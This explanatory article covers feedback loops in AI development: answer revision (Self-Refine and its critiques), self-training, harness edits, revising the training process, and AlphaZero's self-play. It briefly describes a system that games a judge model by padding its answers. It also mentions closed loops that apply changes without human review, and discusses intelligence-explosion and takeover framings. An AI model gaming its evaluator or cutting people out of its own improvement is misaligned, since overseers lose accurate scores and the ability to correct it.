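# Feedback loops in AI development: systems that improve their outputs and systems that improve their training process

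## What a feedback loop can change: the output, the weights or the learning procedure

A feedback loop in AI development is an arrangement in which an AI system helps to improve its own work, itself or its successor. Examples include a chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake, a model whose developers train it on solutions it wrote, and a company whose models write the code for training the next model. Engineers and journalists call all of this "self-improvement", but how long the results last and whether they make the next improvement larger depend mostly on which part of the system changes.

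### The parts of an AI system

The system is usually a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its output depends on its weights, its context and some randomness. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The context is the text the model can use in a given exchange, including the question, any attached documents and everything the model has written so far, such as earlier drafts. Changing the context affects only the current exchange, while changing the weights affects every later answer.

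Training produces a model's weights. Developers choose an architecture (the layout of calculations that use the weights), gather training data, and apply a learning algorithm, the rule for adjusting the weights in response to data and feedback. This process requires code and computing power, or compute. The base model is the model before a given round of training.

A model on its own only produces answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "agent" for a model inside a loop that observes, acts through tools and continues until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible: standing instructions, tool definitions, memory stores, libraries of saved skills, and the code that connects them. Both people and the agent running inside the harness can read and edit it like any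 other software.

The last part is the evaluator, which scores a candidate answer, model or change. It may be a test suite, another model acting as judge, or a person. An evaluator that checks correctness by a reliable rule, such as a proof checker, is called a verifier. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" in these loops only means a higher score from some evaluator. If a judge model gives long answers higher scores, a system that learns to pad its answers has improved only by that judge's standard.

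### What changes, what stays fixed and what lasts

When a model writes a program with a bug, the easiest remedy is to have it read its draft, perhaps along with an error message, and write a second version. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call this self-refinement and write it as r₁ = R(r₀, c), where r₀ is the first response, c is the context and R is the act of refining. Self-refinement changes only the text, so the model is just as likely to make the same mistake when another user asks for the program.

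A developer could instead collect many programs that the model wrote, keep the ones that run correctly, and train the model on them. Deng and colleagues write this as m₁ = I(m₀, D), where the operator I trains the model m₀ on a dataset D that the model helped to make, and returns a new model m₁. They call only this case "self-improvement"; self-training is a narrower name for it. The new weights carry over into every later conversation with every user. The programs are new in each round, but the operator I keeps the same learning algorithm, architecture and rule for deciding which programs enter the dataset. Answers corrected through self-refinement may also make good data for self-training.

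A feedback loop can also change the learning procedure, I. A system might propose a different learning algorithm, a different architecture, a new way to generate and filter data, a new evaluator, or faster training code, replacing I₀ with I₁. Such a change does not improve any existing model. To measure its value, someone has to run the new procedure and compare the resulting model with the one the old procedure would have produced. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, separates the two kinds of improvement by asking "Does the system act better?" and "Does the new procedure teach better?" A fair comparison of the procedures requires the same starting model and equal resources.

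A change to the learning procedure lasts and affects every model that developers train with it. In the simplest version of this loop, the improver, the procedure that proposes changes, stays fixed. But a model trained with the revised learning procedure may then propose the next revision, in which case the loop also changes its own improver.

Harness changes fall between revising an answer and revising the training process. Editing a harness leaves the weights alone, as revising an answer does, but the edits persist and can accumulate indefinitely. A harness can even contain the instructions an agent follows to look for further edits, so changing it can come close to changing the learning procedure. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, gives two examples from software. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the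 edits that survive held-out tests, which use tasks that played no part in choosing the edits. In MetaSkill-Evolve, a fast loop revises skills for particular tasks while a slow loop revises the skill of making skills.

Researchers disagree about whether to count this. Deng and colleagues exclude it because they don't consider storing a new skill in memory analogous to retraining. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classifies edits by their effect. An edit that carries into later interactions is "persistent system adaptation", and it becomes "recursive development" when it alters how the system generates, evaluates or admits future updates. This test seems more useful, because a line of harness code may control either a task or the search for improvements, and its location doesn't show which.

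| Loop | What changes | What stays fixed | What lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revising an answer | The text, r₀ to r₁ | Weights, harness, training process | The text alone |
| Training on self-made data | The weights, m₀ to m₁ | Learning algorithm, architecture, the rule for making and selecting data | The new weights, in every later use |
| Editing the harness | Instructions, tools, memory, surrounding code | Weights and training process | The edited files, for as long as someone runs them |
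| Revising the training process | Learning algorithm, architecture, data recipe, evaluator or training code | The improver, unless a newly trained model takes over its work | The procedure, and its effect on each model it trains |

Some methods don't fit neatly into one row. In test-time training, for instance, the system adjusts its weights while it is in use, in response to the query. Chen and colleagues describe this adjustment as lasting only for the session.

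### Repetition, persistence and compounding

Suppose each round of a feedback loop adds to a numerical measure of capability. If the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the one before, the total approaches 20 but never passes it. If the gain is 10 every round, the total grows steadily without limit and reaches 100 after ten rounds. If the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, each a fifth larger than the last, the total after ten rounds is about 260.

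A loop compounds when the gain from one round makes the next round's gain larger. Of these series, only the rising one fits this definition, but rising gains don't prove that a loop compounds. They may instead come from a developer doubling the compute in every round.

Compounding alone produces only exponential growth. Starting from 50, the rising series gives 50, 60, 72 and 86.4, which is growth of 20 per cent a round. For growth faster than exponential, the percentage itself would have to rise, and whether it does depends on how strong the feedback is relative to the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The series are also measured in rounds, not months. If each round takes much longer than the last, improvement can compound from round to round and still slow down over calendar time.

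A feedback loop does not necessarily compound just because it repeats or its results last. A model can revise one answer fifty times without retaining anything it can use on the next question. A single round of self-training produces lasting changes but does not repeat. Even a developer who repeats self-training ten times and keeps the new weights each time can still get the series that stalls at 20.

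The literature is split over whether the definition of recursive self-improvement should include compounding. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey, defines it as a system taking part in modifying itself, retaining the modifications, and using the revised system for later work and later improvement. The survey treats the possibility that one improvement makes further ones easier as the appeal of the idea, but not as part of the definition. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) requires compounding for the highest level of its scale. To reach that level, a system's gains must grow from one update to the next, and an outside evaluator must confirm this under constant test conditions.

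### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this process of machines helping to design other machines does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. A research organisation of people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers could run the same loop.

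The single self-rewriting program is closer to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This theoretical device can rewrite its own code and instructions, but according to Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence*, it must first produce a formal proof that the change would be beneficial. This requirement rules out changes that would be harmful as defined by the machine's own goal. It also rules out nearly everything an engineer would want to try, since hardly anyone can prove in advance that a new training method will work better than the old one.

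Later writers adopted the vocabulary of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In texts from 2001 and 2007, he used "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand and modify itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), such a system is novel because it improves its capacity to improve as well as its performance at tasks. Yudkowsky contrasted this with "non-recursive optimization", in which one component optimizes another. Ordinary self-training is non-recursive by that definition, because the operator I optimizes the weights and only the weights change. Roman Yampolskiy took up the contrast in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which distinguishes modification alone, "weak" self-improvement and "strong", recursive self-improvement. The paper does not count linear scaling as recursive, because the system gets no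 better at improving itself.

All of this assumes what the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010 called the "proportionality thesis". The thesis, which Cunningham also quotes, holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it is false, each generation of systems could be more intelligent than the last and still add a smaller improvement than the last one did.

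### Rival meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

By 2026 AI companies had working parts of such loops, and the term "recursive self-improvement", often shortened to RSI, was widely used without an agreed meaning. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, sorted the current uses in a note. According to them, everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For some people any such feedback is enough, and in this group they include the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, while Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy.

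Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Favaro and Clark, uses "recursive self-improvement" to describe an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet". OpenAI reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" in a statement quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*. The two companies may agree on the facts and differ only in how they use the term, since today's systems could show early signs of feedback without being able to build a successor autonomously.

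The same organisation, or even the same person, can shift between meanings. In June 2026, the month of the Anthropic essay, Clark's newsletter described both a "maximalist" version, in which a system autonomously builds its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds. Cunningham records both. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework described a compounding loop, in which a system "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" at Meta, a phrase that fits almost any loop in the table above.

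Whether a loop runs without people is a separate question from whether its gains grow. A loop with no people in it could produce successive gains of 10, 5 and 2.5, while a laboratory full of people with good AI tools could produce gains of 10, 12 and 14.4. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly warns that AI doing a growing share of research does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement. The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes. They ask instead how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which data could answer.

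### Two recent classifications

Chen and colleagues (July 2026) replace the single term with a grid. One axis records what the system improves:

- its behaviour in deployment, which takes in revised answers, test-time training and harness edits (393 papers)
- its weights, through a training phase on data, rewards or teaching signals that it generates (340)
- its evaluator (318)
- AI research itself, where the system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and looks for new algorithms (139)

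The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is who validates the improvement. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person reviews each change. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, an automatic signal does the scoring, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a "closed loop", the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

Nearly all the papers have a human on the loop and a fixed external evaluator. Chen and colleagues call this kind of improvement "bounded self-refinement", a broader use of the term than Deng's because it includes training runs as well as revised answers. Very little published work is at the other extreme, open-ended improvement, in which a system changes both itself and the criteria for judging whether it is better. That is some evidence about the state of the field, but it is weaker than it looks from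 the count, because the survey misses unpublished work at AI companies and only one annotator checked the classification.

The other scheme comes from "The Last AI Built by Humans", a September 2026 preprint by Duan and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. It ranks systems by how much of the improvement process they control. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the five levels. At the first, an AI only carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second it chooses how to upgrade itself, at the third it determines what new information or experience it needs, and at the fourth it adapts after deployment. At the fifth it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. The preprint counts only improvements that outlast a single task and pass to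 successor systems, which excludes a chatbot correcting one reply, and it gives no timetable.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that self-improving programs have existed for decades. He said the hard part is the research needed to create a more powerful successor, along with the dependence on human expertise and physical hardware. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford objected to the title because a gradual handover of responsibility may never produce an obvious "last" model built by humans.

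Duan's levels measure control, not which part of the system changes. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, for example, places its loop at the first three levels but uses "recursive self-improvement" only to mean improving an external artifact. The same level number also means different things in different schemes. Level 3 for Duan is a system that determines what experience it needs. For Deng and colleagues, it is a model that collects its own training data but still uses outside tools or verifiers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), it is the highest level, reserved for a revised improver that has produced greater gains than its predecessor under matched conditions.

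## A model that revises its own answer: Self-Refine and its tests

Chen and colleagues consider claims about answer revision easier to test than claims about any other loop in which an AI system improves something. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of answer revision, in which a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it.

### Draft, critique, revise, stop

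Each step is a separate call to the same model, with an instruction that includes a few worked examples.

1. The model receives the task, x, and writes a first draft, y₀.
2. The model receives x and its latest draft, yₜ, and writes feedback on it. The worked examples steer it towards feedback that picks out a particular line or phrase and proposes a particular change.
3. The loop stops if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or if it has reached the maximum number of rounds, which was four in the experiments.
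4. Otherwise the model receives x again, together with all its earlier drafts and feedback, writes yₜ₊₁, and goes back to step 2.

In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. It then generated feedback that the program was slow and could use the formula n(n+1)/2 instead, and it used the formula in its next draft.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time. The table shows each score without the loop, then with it.

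| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Solving maths problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
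| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

The rows use different scales. The maths row gives the percentage of problems solved, while the dialogue row gives the share of head-to-head comparisons each version won, which is why its pairs add up to 100. GPT-4's 49-point gain in dialogue means judges preferred the refined reply about three times as often as the plain one.

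Self-Refine hardly improved results in mathematics, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 per cent of the problems. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed refinements of code and maths. The feedback gave the wrong location for the error in 33 per cent of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. In the remaining 6 per cent, the feedback was good but the model failed to carry it out.

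The gains also shrank from round to round. Averaged over the three models, the score for using the given concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7, so each gain was roughly half the one before.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

Other early work reported that revision did help with reasoning. In Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, an agent that fails at a task writes a note about what went wrong, keeps the note in memory and tries again. Geunwoo Kim and colleagues tested a similar loop, called RCI, and reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

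Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that both teams had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang's group therefore ran the loop with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. With the answer key, the loop stopped as soon as the answer was right.

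| Model and test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | With the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not run |

With the answer key, the loop revises only wrong answers, so a revision can't lower accuracy. Without it, the model has to judge its own work, and on GSM8K GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The collapse on CommonSenseQA happened because the test's wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

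Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the review request, and none raised accuracy. But some of the losses were tiny. With the mildest wording, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem. The results are therefore stronger evidence that revision failed to help than that it always hurts.

Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks. The instruction for the first draft did not clearly require the model to use all the given concepts, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When they added this requirement to the first instruction, the first drafts covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts, more than the 67.0 per cent that Self-Refine had reached after revision. Revising these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent.

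Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning, so it doesn't cover tasks that depend on style or preference. A model may be able to detect rudeness in a reply even when it can't detect an error in a proof. Later work on literary translation is consistent with this. Chen and colleagues describe a study of nine models in which refinement improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original.

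### The arithmetic of repeated revision

Suppose that in each round the model fixes a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If a share p of its answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Accuracy stops changing when each round fixes as many answers as it spoils, which happens at p = a/(a + b). Each round multiplies the gap between the current accuracy and that value by 1 − a − b.

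With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the limit is 0.80 and each round closes a quarter of the gap. Accuracy that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.65, then 0.6875, then about 0.716. A model that starts at 0.90 is above the limit, so one round of revision lowers its accuracy to 0.875. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the limit is one third, and accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.56 and then 0.526.

Revision therefore helps only if a is larger than b × p/(1 − p). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement rises steeply with the model's initial accuracy. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time must fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and a model that is right 95 per cent of the time must do so at more than 19 times the rate. This partly explains why GPT-4 did badly in Huang's maths test. It got 191 of 200 answers right at first, and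 183 after one round of revision. Only nine of its first answers were wrong, so it can have fixed at most nine and must have spoiled between 8 and 17.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published the same model in different notation and tested it. They estimated a and b from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones over five rounds, for eight language models on eight datasets. When they raised or lowered the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula requires. When they supplied a perfect verifier, which makes b zero, accuracy approached 100 per cent.

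The fit depends on a and b staying constant. That is more plausible in this experiment than in Self-Refine, because Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again. Other evidence suggests that a can fall. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) followed three rounds of revision and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving, reaching correction rates of 68 and 61 per cent, while a DeepSeek model levelled off at 20 per cent after the first round. The paper hypothesises that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to fix than a wrong approach. If models fix the easy errors first, accuracy will level off below the limit predicted from the first round.

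Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how many answers revision fixed and how many it spoiled for 29 models with downloadable weights. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The table shows four of these combinations. Zhang ran only one round, so the limits come from putting Zhang's counts into the formula.

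| Model and test | a | b | Limit | Before | After one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.19 | 65% | 17.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.05 | 87% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 0.48 | 0.04 | 92% | 79.5% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 0.40 | 0.03 | 92% | 66.6% | 77.8% |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors. The larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones but still lost accuracy, because its initial accuracy was above its limit. The two DeepSeek models, trained to reason at length, fixed a large share of their errors and changed few right answers to wrong ones.

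These rates depend on the whole set-up, so they don't carry over from one prompt or task to another. Zhang tested five wordings of the revision request on 11 models. The more forcefully the wording told a model to change its answer, the more the extra spoiled answers outnumbered the extra fixes. In Reitich's experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8 per cent of 500 arithmetic problems alone, but 67.4 per cent after reading a solution by another model, Mistral. Mistral improved from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent after reading Llama's solutions.

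One remedy is to revise only the answers that look doubtful. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while using a trained filter to choose which answers to revise raised it to 86.0. But for another model on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56 to 84 per cent, and using the filter eliminated the gain. Zhang treats the filter results as exploratory.

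### Training a model to check itself

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to verify and correct their own work. This method adjusts a model's weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. Much of the correction now happens inside a single long answer, where the model writes "Wait" and reworks a step before giving a result.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested whether the word "Wait" tracks real mistakes by planting errors in partly finished reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "Wait" after 47.1 per cent of the passages with a planted error and 19.9 per cent of the clean ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. Training therefore made the model better at telling the two apart, though it also produced some more false alarms. But writing "Wait" only flags a step, which is useful only if the model then repairs it correctly.

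Genuine revisions are harder to count. In a small audit of 60 sentences from the same study, experts found that the rate of genuine revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent during training. Two language models were also used to judge the same sentences, and the labels from one showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent because it had counted many non-revisions as revisions at the start of training.

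Tests like Huang's don't capture this kind of correction, because it happens before the first answer is complete and so counts towards p. The better a model gets at it, the fewer errors remain for a second pass to fix, and the smaller b has to be for that pass to improve accuracy.

### Feedback from outside

According to Chen and colleagues, almost every new refinement method in their survey takes its critique from an external signal, such as the result of running the code or calling a solver, rather than from the model's own assessment of its answer.

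*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that extracts each mathematical claim as a model finishes writing it and checks the claim while the model continues reasoning. If the check fails, the program interrupts the model, deletes everything after the faulty step and appends a short note, for instance that the left side of an equation equals −0.193147 and the right side 0.140186. The note doesn't contain the correct derivation, so the model still has to find it.

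*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models only that an answer was wrong and compared the results with unaided revision. The gain ranged from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Even these gains may overstate the models' ability to correct themselves, because each question had four options. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the rest would fix a third of its errors without any reasoning. An outside check on the answer detects the error, but the model still has to repair it, which is a separate ability.

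### Revising compared with trying again

A loop that calls the model several times also has to do better than other ways of using those calls. The usual comparison is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. Madaan and colleagues made a related comparison with four plain samples from ChatGPT, and people preferred Self-Refine's output to all four. On reasoning tasks, sampling several answers has mostly worked better than refining one.

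Much of the evidence concerns debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. In Huang's test on GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0 per cent, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison with 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but it had no distinguishable advantage over a majority vote of nine answers on either test. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, but voting gave the same benefit with less than a third of the tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

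Refinement takes a lot of compute because the model has to reread its earlier drafts and feedback. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) estimates compute as twice the number of weights for every token that the model reads or writes, so a long history adds compute even when the new draft is short. Careful control over when to stop can reduce the compute needed. *CoRefine* (2026) uses a very small additional network that decides from the model's confidence whether to continue, and it averages 2.7 rounds. On a set of competition maths problems, one model scored 90.0 per cent with this method and took about 12 per cent less time than a vote over 20 samples, which scored 90.6 per cent.

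Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, testing 34 configurations of four methods, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A single pass of step-by-step reasoning scored 64.3 per cent. With up to about 20 times the compute, self-consistency reached 68.7, debate 70.0 and mixture-of-agents 71.4. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer independently, further copies read all the answers and write improved ones, and a final call merges the results.

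The 7.1-point gain therefore came from a method that starts with several independent drafts. Self-refinement, in which the model revises a single draft, scored below the single pass despite using more compute. A likely explanation is that disagreements between independent drafts show where an error may be, which a single draft can't do.

Unlike in the two earlier comparisons, debate scored higher than voting here when both used the same amount of compute. Wunderlich and colleagues attribute their result to better settings, with more agents than rounds. But the lead is only 1.3 points, and with 1,000 questions the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so it is still unclear which method is better.

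Extra compute also had diminishing returns. Self-consistency levelled off at around 10 samples and debate at around four agents, though mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. On questions of medium difficulty, average accuracy rose from 53.0 to 58.6 per cent with up to five times the compute, and to only 61.5 per cent with 15 to 20 times. Accuracy rose most on the hardest questions, but from a very low base of 8.4 per cent to 17.4 per cent. Wunderlich and colleagues also found that calling a larger model once can be a better use of compute than calling a smaller model many times.

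### Why the loop is bounded, and what can outlast it

Revision would compound only if each round made the next one more productive, by raising a or lowering b. Nothing in the loop does this reliably, since the weights stay fixed. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a simplified model can learn from scored attempts in its context alone, so later drafts can in principle benefit from earlier ones. In practice, however, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* allowed up to five passes and found almost no new information after the first revision.

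If 20 calls raise accuracy from 64 to 71 per cent on today's questions, accuracy on tomorrow's questions still starts at 64 per cent, and the user has to pay for another 20 calls to raise it.

Only the output itself can last. A person or a program can save a refined answer and use it elsewhere, as when a programmer adds the faster summing function to a shared code library for others to use. They can also choose which revisions to save. If a test suite rejects every revision that breaks the code, the old version stays in place and b falls to zero for whatever the tests cover. Without such a check, spoiled answers enter the library along with the fixed ones.

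Some saved outputs feed back into the system that made them. An agent can store a revised tool or instruction in its own harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it rewrites its code. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer cycle in which outputs from one stage become training signals for the next. The game-playing program AlphaZero worked this way, training its network on moves that a search had improved.

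## A game player trained on its own games: AlphaZero

DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, developed AlphaZero from its earlier Go programs. The first, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Both versions learned from records of expert human games, then improved through self-play (playing against themselves). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started from random weights and was given only the rules. AlphaZero followed two months later and applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

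AlphaGo Zero's improvements last, unlike those made by revising an answer, because after training its network can immediately suggest moves that it previously needed a long search to find.

### How search results become weights

The network takes a board position, s, and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move. The other is v, a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

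1. From the current position, the search follows a path through positions it has already explored. At each one it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average forecast for the positions explored beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
2. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates Q and N for every move on the path.
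3. After 1,600 of these passes, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, and draws its move from them.

The bonus first directs the search to the moves the network rated highest, and it shrinks for each move as the search visits that move more often. A move the network rated poorly can still receive most of the visits if the search finds that it leads to good positions.

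The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the result, z. Each position then becomes a training example (s, π, z), and training adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network forecast 0.4 for a player who went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search changed them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the term is 1.18. It falls to 0.80 if the network learns to match the search's probabilities. The third term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games, and the constant c sets the size of the penalty.

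The updated network guides the search in the next games, so the search starts from better suggestions and produces better targets. Silver and colleagues used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of the time, to measure how much the search adds. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was slightly weaker than the 2015 AlphaGo, which used search, so the network had learned only part of what the search could find.

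Nothing in the loop checks π directly. If the search favors a bad move, the network is trained to favor it too. Only z can correct this. When the move loses games, the forecasts for the positions after it fall, and later searches avoid it. But this only works if the opponent plays well enough to exploit the move.

### Games, hours and match results

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained the same type of network to imitate human experts. That network predicted human moves better and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

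In a second run, the researchers trained a larger network over 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and it used the same algorithm with human data and hand-designed features.

In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to score 55 per cent against the best earlier one before it could generate games. AlphaZero simplified the loop by dropping this test and updating a single network continually. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports the results in the table.

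| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Program overtaken during training | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours |
| Final match of 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

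DeepMind (2018) later reported a slower run for Go, in which AlphaZero trained for 13 days. It took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero's strength rose steeply in all three games and then flattened. In shogi, it went from random moves to the level of Elmo, a champion program, in the first 110,000 of 700,000 training steps. The remaining 590,000 steps added only about 400 Elo points, judging by its score in the final match. In chess, its lead over Stockfish was about 100 points 400,000 steps after reaching Stockfish's level, although frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess. Each round of this loop helps the next, because a better network produces better training data, but the gains shrank as training went on, so they did not compound over the whole run.

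### Why the loop worked

The rules of the game provide a perfect check on who won, and the search uses them to determine exactly which position follows each move. Developers who train language models on the models' own solutions have a comparable check only for some tasks, such as maths problems with known answers.

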